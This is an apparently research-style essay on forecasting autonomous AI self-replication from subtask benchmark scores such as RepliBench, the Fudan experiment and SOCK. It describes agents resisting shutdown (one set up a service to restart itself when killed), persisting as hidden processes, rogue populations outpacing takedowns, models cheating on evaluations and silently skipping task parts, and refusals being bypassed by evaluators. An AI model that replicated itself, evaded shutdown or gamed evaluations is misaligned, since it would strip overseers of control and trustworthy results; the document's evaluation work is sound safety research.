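# Forecasting autonomous AI replication from subtask scores

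## Autonomous replication and the argument from subtask scores to a date

An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains computing resources, installs working copies of itself there and keeps them running, all without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, counts a replica of a system built on a large language model as complete only if it includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the application code around the model and the software environment in which both run. Besides copying these files, the system must pay for or otherwise obtain a machine big enough to run the model, and be able to notice when a copy has stopped working.

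Autonomous replication is worrying mainly because it makes an agent harder to shut down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because someone has to disable every copy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control among the four systemic risks that developers have to assess, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomous replication as one of eight properties that contribute to it. Two leading companies, however, now give replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first made replication a trigger for a stronger tier of safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint"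 in 2024 and dropped it from that tier's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

Whether a model would try to replicate is a separate question from whether it could. The forecasts at issue here concern the second.

Evaluators mostly divide replication into subtasks and score those, rather than giving an agent money and an internet connection and seeing whether it copies itself. No responsible evaluator can run that test in full, because success would be the accident the test is meant to prevent. Uuk and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, highly realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may never be possible. A full run also ties up large machines, real accounts and a human supervisor, and an evaluator comparing a dozen models needs many runs. Testing the whole process also gives little warning, because every result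 is a failure until the first success.

### The 2023 report

The approach goes back to ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluation group now called METR. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the group's framework to July 2023. The group's report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines and improve them, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

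The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody else had already leaked or stolen them. They cared about the threshold because a model's risks become much harder to bound beyond it. An evaluator would have to consider what the system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which might be earning money or training a successor.

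The team then wrote 12 subtasks, which are separately tested pieces of the replication process. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. The hardest included fine-tuning a language model to handle longer texts and phishing a student who had agreed to take part. In the phishing exercise, the evaluators intercepted every email and played the student's side. Perhaps the clearest example of a subtask is setting up GPT-J, a freely available language model, on a rented server, since a system that can install itself ought to be able to install something smaller. The team chose varied obstacles so that an improvement in one skill would not raise all the results at once.

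A language model on its own only produces text, so the team had to build agents by wrapping each model in software called a scaffold. The scaffold calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and a memory of what it has done. The simplest of the four agents was OpenAI's GPT-4 with a command line. The other three used a more elaborate scaffold that let the model browse the web and hand work to new subagents. One ran on GPT-4, one on a pre-release version of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude.

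Four agents each attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Nine runs ended in completion and three in partial completion. Between them, the agents completed only four of the tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the day's most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. In one phishing run of more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing web page and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a sign-up form. Another agent, asked to make sure its own software would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have killed that software if the real program had been on the machine. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from capable of replicating in the wild.

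Later test suites are bigger and score more finely. RepliBench, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 task families, each a group of subtasks that test the same skill at different difficulties. A family on renting servers might begin with a provider that requires only payment and end with one that also requires proof of identity. AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at a task, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators then compare pass rates across successive model generations, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

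End-to-end success is a much stricter standard, requiring a system to complete the whole process in one run without a human repairing or restarting anything. If an agent rents a server and copies its weights across, but a person then fixes a broken installation so that the copy can start, the run does not count. Air and colleagues note that RepliBench never combines its subtasks into one such run.

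### Four premises

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the RepliBench families, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. It is tempting to extend that line and read off a date. AISI warns that its report is not a forecast, and the warning is easy to justify, because a date for unaided replication follows from scores like these only if four things are true. (A "stage" here is a step that must succeed for the whole process to succeed.)

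1. Scores are comparable between model generations, and they will keep rising.
2. Success rates at the separate stages combine into a success rate for the whole process in a known way.
3. No required stage lags far behind the others or lies outside the test.
4. Success in the test carries over to real conditions.

The first premise supplies a curve of scores over time. It is more questionable than it looks, because each score measures a model and a scaffold together. In 2023 an independent programmer reran most of the ARC Evals tasks with GPT-4 and a home-made scaffold, as described in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*. This agent completed all four of the tasks that the original agents had managed between them. It also set up a Bitcoin wallet, which all four original agents had failed to do. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed (the programmer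 reworded one task to get round a refusal, and ran the agent on a laptop). Still, GPT-4 was the model in both cases, and the score changed. If scaffolds improve alongside models, part of any upward trend comes from scaffolds, and there is no particular reason for the two to keep improving at the same pace. Kinniment and colleagues were also wary on this point, and knew of no evidence that performance on tests of this kind improves continuously as models grow.

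Even if the curve for subtask scores is sound, the argument needs premise 2 to turn it into a curve for the whole task. The simplest rule is to multiply the stages' pass rates together, but this is right only if problems at one stage don't affect the chance of problems at the next, and each stage starts from the clean state that the test provides. In practice, combining the stages introduces further errors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to string them together.

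Premise 3 concerns the differences between stages that an average score hides. A model can raise its overall score considerably by improving at stages it had nearly mastered, while barely improving at the stage that would stop it. AISI found some unevenness of this sort in 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay installed. A test can also leave out a stage altogether. The ARC Evals agents were often unable to open accounts with web services, so the team gave them working credentials for most of the tasks. This was sensible if the aim was to learn about the other steps, but a high score on those tasks would have revealed little about whether an agent could open the accounts itself.

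On the fourth premise, AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and adds that a system in the wild would have to complete several of them in sequence while remaining undetected. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of loss-of-control properties and gave none the top mark for how well its findings would generalise beyond the laboratory. Only two of the studies dealt with replication. One tested many separate tasks and counted as evidence against current models having the ability, while the other tested fewer but more integrated scenarios and counted as evidence for it. The reviewers rated the evidence "speculative" as a result. Their review covers studies only up to mid-2025. Air and colleagues have since had models complete a laboratory version of the whole process, but against deliberately weak targets, and premise 4 concerns whether success under such conditions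 would carry over to the wild.

These errors can make the forecast date too early or too late. The date is too early if the subtasks leave out a necessary stage, if one stage lags behind the others, or if the real world is less forgiving than the test. It is too late if someone builds a better scaffold or fine-tunes a model for the purpose. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes may also do better over a long run than the product of its subtask scores suggests. A forecaster therefore cannot treat the extrapolated date as a lower or upper bound without first making a case for which of these errors is largest.

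### Failing a subtask and passing one

Kinniment and colleagues designed their tasks to be easier than replication. They were fairly confident that any agent able to replicate and adapt in messy real conditions could solve most or all of the 12 tasks. If that is right, an agent that fails most of them probably cannot replicate. But an agent that passes all 12 might still be unable to replicate, because it might fail at something harder or at doing everything in a row.

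The difference shows up clearly in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Write $C$ for "this agent can replicate unaided". After a pass,

$$\frac{P(C\mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg C\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \neg C)}$$

and likewise after a failure, with "fail" in place of "pass". Take some invented numbers. Capable agents pass the suite 95% of the time, incapable ones pass it 60% of the time (the tasks are easy, after all), and the evaluator starts at even odds. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, and the probability of capability falls from 50% to about 11%. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability creeps up to 61%.

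Harder tasks would make a pass more informative but a failure less so. Suppose incapable agents now pass only 10% of the time, but capable ones pass only 70% of the time, because some fail at an obstacle they would have found a way round in real life. A pass then raises the evaluator's probability that the agent is capable from 50% to about 88%, while a failure lowers it only to 25%. One suite cannot easily be the best both for showing that an agent has the ability and for ruling it out, and the 2023 suite leaned towards ruling it out.

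Even a failure needs careful interpretation. It is direct evidence about an agent but only indirect evidence about the model inside, as the Bitcoin wallet shows. Fine-tuning can also change the result. The release version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, although OpenAI had tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for replication. Models often refused to do parts of the phishing task, but the ARC Evals overseers edited the refusals out and let the run continue, because they wanted to measure ability and a refusal is not evidence of inability. Failures also go out of date. Kinniment and colleagues said that, without further testing during training, their results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, which they pictured as having perhaps a hundred times the effective computing power.

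AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. If the subtasks are necessary for replication, and the agents tested are about as good as anyone could build from the model, then extrapolating the scores to near the maximum forecasts when the test will stop providing evidence that the model can't replicate itself. Unaided replication could arrive at about that time or years later, and the subtask scores alone cannot settle which.

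## What counts as full replication, and which parts are tested

Any forecast date also depends on what the forecaster counts as replication. Researchers have used the word for feats of very different difficulty. Models could probably manage some of the easier ones by mid-2024, while the hardest would mean surviving on the open internet against people trying to stop it. Four end points cover most of the range:

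1. The agent starts a second copy of itself on a machine it already controls (a local copy).
2. The agent gets a working copy running on a new machine (an installed copy).
3. The copies make further copies (a chain). A copy's generation is the number of copying steps between it and the first agent.
4. The copies pay their own way and survive attempts to remove them (a self-sustaining population).

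A local copy is a low bar because the agent already has somewhere to run it. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents work inside a managed cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops programs on request. They are given manuals, logs and an ordinary operational job, such as spreading traffic evenly over several servers. An agent counts as replicating if it allocates available resources and gets a working replica running there. This setup is good for testing whether agents copy themselves when the job gives them a reason to, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find a machine of their own.

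### The Fudan experiment

In March 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate end to end. The team's paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, defines self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functionality on a device the system has access to.

Each system combined a different open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) with the same scaffold. The scaffold let the model run commands, read messages from background programs and declare the task finished. At every turn, it also prompted the model to explain the current state, list what was missing, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead.

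The agent began each trial in a container, a lightweight virtual machine. The team told it to replicate itself in a second container and included the credentials for requesting one. The agent had to log in, transfer its code and weights, install missing software, and start both the server that runs the model and the agent program that accepts tasks. The team had deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list. A trial succeeded if both programs were running in the second container and the new agent answered a greeting from the tester. Each system got ten trials of up to 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size, and nobody intervened during a trial.

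The systems built on Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in seven of ten trials. A system whose model has only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. No system succeeded if its model scored below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. The count of 11 covers every system that succeeded at least once (the paper elsewhere gives nine), so it includes some very unreliable replicators. A system with a true success rate of 10% would be counted about two times in three, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$.

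OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion about their own flagship models. According to the Fudan team, both companies found that their models completed few of the key subtasks, although public leaderboards ranked those models well above the ones that succeeded at Fudan. A difference in general ability therefore can't explain the disagreement. The team attributes it to the scaffolds and suspects that the companies failed to draw out what their models could do, but it couldn't confirm this because neither company had published enough detail.

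The tasks differed too, so the results are hard to compare. OpenAI asked its models to set up Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, behind a server compatible with OpenAI's interface. Google DeepMind's agents had to install the same model on a rented cloud machine and, in another task, adapt a web-browsing agent to run on a local model. The Fudan agents had their own working installation as an example, including a script for starting the model server. OpenAI's staff also read through runs that had apparently passed and rejected them because the models had silently left major parts of the task undone, in several cases by using an easier model than Mistral 7B.

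The Fudan experiment tested a real skill, debugging an unfamiliar installation. Copying the files took little skill. In about 90% of cases the agents moved the whole project folder with a single command, and one successful run by Qwen2.5-72B took only 32 steps. Starting the model server was harder. One Mistral-Large agent tried a command that the machine couldn't find, fixed that, pointed the command at the wrong file, read the file to see why it was wrong, and searched the disk until it found the right one. Llama-3.3-70B overcame about 90% of such obstacles. The smaller Mistral-Nemo, which never replicated in ten trials, overcame them about half as often as Mistral-Large. In some extra runs with Qwen2.5-72B, the team removed basic software from the target machine, blocked the network ports or filled the disk. The agent still succeeded, in the last case by deleting existing files.

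The sceptic is right about the rest of the process, though. The team supplied the machine and the credentials, and treats obtaining resources as a separate ability. The "new" machine was a second container on the same physical server, so shutting down that server would have stopped both copies.

Based on the release dates of the successful models, the Fudan team thinks that models may have been able to replicate, by its definition, since June 2024. OpenAI published its negative assessments in December 2024 and February 2025. A forecaster who extrapolated the companies' subtask scores at that time would have been predicting a date for something that, by the Fudan definition, had already happened.

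### SOCK

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, proposed a ladder in place of a single threshold. Their benchmark grades replication and persistence separately.

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its own folder | Stops when the parent program stops |
| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Continues as a hidden background process |
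| 2 | Copies to a neighbouring container or virtual machine | Relaunches on a schedule |
| 3 | Copies to a remote machine | Restarts automatically as part of the system |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Persists in the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies across many systems | Persists in hardware or beneath the operating system |

Eight models attempted five tasks, and 26 of the 40 model–task pairs succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, Grok 4 passed three, and GPT-5 and three Claude models passed two each. The highest level reached was 2 on both scales, but no task tested a higher level, so a model capable of reaching the top level on both scales would have got the same result.

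The top replication task is also easier than its place on the ladder suggests. An agent has to copy its code into a neighbouring container and report where the copy is, but it doesn't have to start the copy, and it doesn't copy a model. By default the containers have about a gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of any large model in the test. A pass at level 2 therefore falls short of an installed copy in the Fudan sense. The 14 failures are also hard to interpret because Raizada and colleagues don't say whether any were refusals.

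SOCK's overall score would be especially bad to extrapolate. It rewards speed, low detectability and low resource use as well as success, so it could rise simply because models had become quicker. It is also a geometric mean over the five tasks, so one very low result drags it down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed five but came last.

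### From one copy to a population

Neither experiment let the copies make copies. The Fudan trials ended when the new agent answered the greeting, and SOCK allows one copying step per task. The Fudan team argues that an exact copy has the same potential to replicate as the original. That is true of the software, but the copy may run in worse conditions. In the Fudan experiment, the first agent's container had seven graphics processors and the copy's had one. Raizada and colleagues add that longer chains of copies bring new problems, because copies have to coordinate and an agent's decisions get worse as its working memory fills up.

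Experiments in 2026 went further. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions whose copies use the graphics processors of the machines they reach to run and to work out how to reach more. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified evaluations. But according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters, not itself. That is not self-replication by the Fudan definition, because the copy lacks the original's functionality. Whether such a chain could continue would depend on what the smaller model can do.

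The self-sustaining population is a much more demanding end point. METR described it as a distinct threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarise as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give explicit conditions for something similar. The first is that an agent's expected revenue $R$ over some period must at least cover its total costs $C$:

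$$\mathbb{E}[R]\geq C$$

The total includes running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and wasting effort on failed attempts.

The evidence on income is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that, according to a LinkedIn post, earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a different system, the model MiniMax M2.5, which costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would clear about $32 a week before paying for servers, tools and fees. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that ran for months in the open. One of them earned the project's first income around day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of its essays, but the project was still subsidising its running costs.

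Income alone doesn't make a population hard to remove. An agent with plenty of money still stops if it runs on one machine and the hosting company closes the account. Qu and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that new copies must appear faster than others remove them:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy produces another every 10 days on average and lasts an average of 8 days before somebody deletes it. The daily copying rate is 0.1 and the daily removal rate is 0.125, so the population dies out. If copies last 12 days instead, the removal rate drops to about 0.083 and the population doubles roughly every six weeks on average. Even then, if the rates are constant and the copies' fates are independent, a lineage that starts from a single copy dies out with probability 0.083/0.1, or about five times in six.

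A modest change in how quickly hosting companies react could thus move a population from growth to extinction, even if the model stays the same. Predicting when this end point will be reached therefore depends partly on predicting how defenders will respond, which subtask scores don't measure.

Computing power matters for both conditions, because an agent needs machines that it can afford and keep using. The Toronto prototype pays nothing because it runs on other people's machines, but their owners can remove it. The population must also adapt as platforms change their rules and sources of income disappear, so an agent has to revise its own strategy or code without breaking what already works. Qu and colleagues regard doing this reliably as an open problem.

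Public tests measure parts of this. Air and colleagues describe RepliBench as having separate tasks on obtaining resources and on persisting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down the agent's services to reclaim resources. The Fudan team told one agent to stop anyone from killing its process. The agent set up a service that restarted it when the researchers killed the process by hand, though they ran the test only once. None of these opponents studies the agent and changes tactics, as a determined hosting company would. SOCK leaves out money and buying computing power, although Raizada and colleagues consider both central to the higher levels of persistence. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark that sets an agent's revenue against its costs.

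### Hosted models and human helpers

An agent can also copy itself without copying its language model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one such agent from another. Anyone can download the rest of the scaffold, and the language model typically runs on a company's servers. To replicate, the agent gets access to a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies the text files across and starts the program. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters would take up about a terabyte, some 20 million times the size of those text files.

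Copying an agent without its model's weights doesn't count as replication under the Fudan definition, or under that of Air and colleagues, who require the prompts, weights and scaffold to move together. The Fudan team mainly used open-weight models for this reason. If an agent depends on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI switches them off, the agent and its copies stop.

Still, the second OpenClaw agent would behave like the first, run somewhere else and be able to start a third, so it is natural enough to call it a copy. The *persona self replication experiment* (2026) makes the weights look even less essential to an agent's identity. A persona (a stable character that a model adopts) running on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o directed its own replication onto ordinary GPT-4o and then onto Llama-3.3-70B, a different company's model. The original had a hard time telling the offspring from itself.

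A forecaster should give the two kinds of copying separate dates. Copying without weights requires much less skill, and eggsyntax expects it to become a practical problem sooner. RepliBench already covers this case as "API only". The inequality above is easiest to apply when copies disappear one at a time, and it misses the risk that a model provider could learn to recognise these agents and cut off every copy using its models at once. The agents could switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model once those are good enough to run long-lived agents. If they had to run the open-weight model themselves, they would again need large machines and a working installation.

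The other awkward case is an agent that does everything itself except for one step, such as passing an identity check. Strictly, it doesn't replicate without human help, but how much this matters depends on how often the step recurs. If a person opens one account and the agent can rent a thousand machines through it, the population can then grow without further help. But if every copy needs its own check, the population can grow only as fast as people pass the checks.

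It also matters whether the agent recruits the human helper or the evaluator provides the help. eggsyntax notes that people might help at any stage because an agent persuades or pays them, or because they like the idea. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. An agent that hires someone to pass an identity check is obtaining a resource, as it does when it rents a server, so it would be odd to allow only the server. But when an evaluator steps in because the agent is stuck, the run would have ended without that help. A sensible rule would allow helpers the agent recruits and exclude help the evaluator supplies. The Fudan agents received their login details in the instruction, so by that rule they had outside help in every successful run.

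## What rising percentage scores can and cannot predict

The best public evidence for the first premise is the RepliBench trend in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI summarises it as a rise from 5%, for the best model of early 2023, to 60%. In AISI's chart, the first two scores above 60% appear in the second quarter of 2025.

These scores come from 11 simplified evaluations drawn from four parts of the replication process: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it in place.

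A model's score is its average pass rate across the tasks, with ten attempts at each. AISI plots the scores against the models' release dates and draws a stepped line through the best result so far. The line stays flat when a new model does worse, never falling, and a lucky high score sets its level until a higher one replaces it. Two models scored above 60%, so luck is a less likely explanation for reaching that level than if only one had.

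AISI began testing in November 2023, so it must have tested the early-2023 model after its release. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but kept the original release date. If the later versions were better, their scores are too high for their dates, and improvement was faster than the chart shows.

AISI says the report isn't a forecast, because its evaluations don't capture everything that determines a capability's real-world impact. AISI planned regular editions, but by late November 2026 its blog had announced neither a second edition nor newer replication scores. Anyone extending the trend today is therefore starting from a figure about a year and a half old.

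### Extending the line

Suppose the scores were exactly 5% and 60%, two years apart. A straight line through them rises 27.5 percentage points a year, so it covers the remaining 40 points in 40/27.5 ≈ 1.5 years. If the 60% score dates from mid-2025, the line reaches 100% around the end of 2026 and about 115%, an impossible score, six months later. It also falls below zero about two months before the first score. A straight line can be a good approximation in the middle of the range, but it is unreliable near 100%, where a forecaster needs it to predict when models will pass nearly everything.

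The usual remedy is to extend the log-odds instead. If $p$ is the success rate, its log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. They are zero at 50%, about 2.9 at 95% and about 4.6 at 99%, and they have no maximum. In the example, they rise each year by

$$\frac{\ln(0.60/0.40)-\ln(0.05/0.95)}{2}=\frac{0.41+2.94}{2}\approx 1.67$$

At that pace the score reaches 95% after about 1.5 more years, 99% after 2.5 and 99.9% after nearly four. It never reaches 100%.

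Log-odds make sense here because how much a ten-point gain means depends on where it starts. Improving from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's failures, while improving from 89% to 99% removes about nine tenths.

Forecasters use S-shaped curves, which are straight lines in log-odds. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits one to the best scores on benchmarks for software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares an S-curve with a more flexible one on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and finds the two largely similar. That comparison plots scores against the computing power used in training, so it supports a steady rise in log-odds over time only if computing power, or whatever else drives the scores, also grows steadily.

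AISI's two headline figures are not enough to show which curve is right. A straight line and a log-odds curve both fit the two points exactly. So does an S-curve that levels off at 80%, as scores might if a fifth of the tasks were broken or needed something no model could get.

| Years after the first score | Straight line | Constant rise in log-odds | S-curve levelling off at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
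| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 76% |
| 4 | 115% | 98% | 79% |

In year 3 the first two curves are only about a point apart, so a new score from mid-2026 could hardly have chosen between them. The intermediate models on AISI's chart are potentially more useful, since the same two curves are about ten points apart in year 1. But the scores are noisy. AISI calculates a standard error by dividing the spread of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 11 tasks and a spread of 35 points, which would be unremarkable, the standard error is about 11 points. (Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, because the models attempt the same tasks.)

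Errors of that size change the forecast date considerably. The log-odds curve reaches 95% after about two more years if the second score should have been 49%, but after only about one if it should have been 71%. The first score creates as much uncertainty, because AISI gives it only as "less than 5%". If it was 1%, the log-odds curve would reach 95% in one year instead of one and a half, while the straight line would hardly change. The gap between early 2023 and summer 2025 is also closer to two and a half years than two, and using two and a half makes each of these waits a quarter longer.

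### What else moves a score

All of this assumes that the score measures ability, but the score also depends on choices that evaluators and developers make, starting with the choice of tasks.

Suppose a suite has six easy tasks and four very hard ones. Scores could rise to 60% within a year or two as models master the easy tasks, then stay there for a long time. With two easy tasks and eight hard ones, the same models would stall at 20%. Scores rise smoothly only if the tasks are spread fairly evenly in difficulty, and even then the pace depends on how closely the evaluators spaced them.

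Two models can also have the same average score of 60% for different reasons. One might pass six out of ten tasks every time and never pass the other four, while another might pass each task 60% of the time. The first lacks some abilities and the second needs to become more reliable, and there is no particular reason to expect those problems to take equally long to solve. The models in AISI's tests were probably between these two cases, since the best scores in the four parts of the process ranged from 46% to 84%.

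If AISI had counted a task as passed when any of the ten attempts succeeded, the first model would still score 60%, but the second would score $1-0.4^{10}$, or more than 99.9%. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt on every task would score about 40%. Best-of-ten scoring could thus turn a rise from 5% to 60% into a rise from 40% to almost 100%, leaving almost no further increase to extrapolate.

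Real models gain less than this from extra attempts, and the gain varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget. Ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, where agents do practical jobs at a command line. Newer models generally gained less, so best-of-ten scores would tend to show a flatter trend than single-attempt scores.

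Which score is more relevant to replication depends on the step. An agent can retry a failed installation any number of times, but it may not get a second attempt at an identity check if the company bans it after the first.

#### The budget for each attempt

A third influence is the limit on how much work the agent may do, which evaluators usually set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On the log-odds curve above, going from 5% to 30% takes fifteen months. A forecaster who compared an old model's score at 2 million tokens with a new model's score at 50 million could mistake the effect of the higher limit for more than a year of progress.

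Giving every model the same token budget removes budget differences from the comparison, but a small budget can make the trend too shallow because it holds back newer models more, as they make better use of extra tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens makes the fitted trend in task length about 60% steeper for models of the past year. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range rather than at a single budget.

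It is hard to guess how large this effect is for RepliBench. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with token budgets well above the usual ones on five benchmarks unrelated to hacking. Scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about one point on TerminalBench and less than that on the other two. The usual TerminalBench budget is already large, which may be why more tokens added so little. METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a raw score is fine if a larger budget barely changes it, but that the metric has to take the budget into account if a larger one raises the score a lot. AISI says it often gives models less computing power than they could use, so its replication scores may be too low.

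#### Refusals, faults and cheating

Models sometimes refuse to attempt a replication task, and the evaluator must decide whether to count those runs as failures. In Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* (2026), a listing of results from one replication test, GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs. About a third of the remaining 36 produced a copy that responded. Counting the refusals as failures would lower the success rate from 33% to about 15%.

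Refusals can distort a trend whether evaluators count them as failures or drop them. If refusals count as failures, a company can lower its next model's score by training it to refuse, without making it any less able to replicate. If evaluators drop refusals, they have fewer runs left, and those runs may underrepresent the tasks the model refused most often.

Technical faults have a similar effect. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 agent transcripts and found tool-use faults as well as refusals. A fault that makes a task impossible lowers the maximum score, which might produce the third curve in the table.

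Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The tactics included searching online for the answers, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of how the model was trained matter more. If cheating inflated every score equally, the trend would still be roughly right, but if it depends on how each company trained each model, it can create jumps in scores that look like progress. AISI didn't report these results for RepliBench, so it's unclear how far they apply there.

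A model's score can also overstate its ability if the test has leaked into its training data. This is less likely for AISI's high-risk tasks than for a fully public benchmark, because AISI withholds the details of those tasks.

#### Saturation

Scores near the maximum are less useful for telling models apart. A model at 99% fails a quarter as often as a model at 96%, but they are only three points apart on a percentage chart. Measuring the difference takes many attempts. With 11 tasks and ten attempts at each, a score of 99% means about one failure in 110 attempts, and one more failure would lower it to about 98%. A suite of that size could hardly show whether a model had reached 99%, even though the log-odds forecast of when that will happen may look precise to a few months.

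### Scaffolds and the ceiling

A better scaffold can improve a score about as much as a better model. AISI tested the strongest model available at each date on SWE-bench, a public benchmark made from real software problems, both in a minimal scaffold and in the best scaffold anyone outside AISI had built for it. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the minimal scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation.

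The gap has since narrowed. AISI suggests that good scaffolds may matter less for newer models, that the benchmark may be close to saturation, or that developers may not yet have had time to build scaffolds for the latest models. These explanations have different implications for replication. If newer models need less help, scores from a simple scaffold will gradually become a better guide to what models can do, but if developers just need more time, those scores will keep understating the models' abilities.

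Improving an agent's scaffold can take little work. AISI spent two weeks improving an agent for cyber tasks, mainly by changing its instructions and tools, and raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points with the same model. On the straight line above, a ten-point gain takes more than four months. AISI's best scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so a fixed token budget achieves much more with a good scaffold.

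AISI warns that it may be underestimating what models can do at their best, because it limits computing power, often cannot fine-tune the models, and doesn't always build a custom scaffold. If addressing these limitations raised every model's log-odds by the same amount, the curve would reach every score earlier by the same length of time. An increase of 1.67, for instance, would turn 60% into 89% and make each date a year earlier. But if newer models benefit more from the extra effort, as they do from extra tokens, the true curve is also steeper than the measured one.

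### How much of the rise is ability

The rise from 5% to 60% probably reflects real improvement. It is several times larger than any plausible standard error, and stronger models have improved even when the test stayed the same. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive generations from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), using the same scaffold and budgets. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. Later models had more tasks within reach on all five main benchmarks, and also on a separate set of cyber tasks with partly different models. They also solved those tasks more reliably everywhere except on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. None of the tests concerned replication, but installing software and repairing a broken configuration resemble TerminalBench's command-line work, so similar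 progress on RepliBench would not be surprising.

The first premise is therefore partly right. Scores have risen, much of the rise probably reflects better models, and the next generation will probably score higher than the last on most tasks. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of the tasks in its studies of computing budgets.

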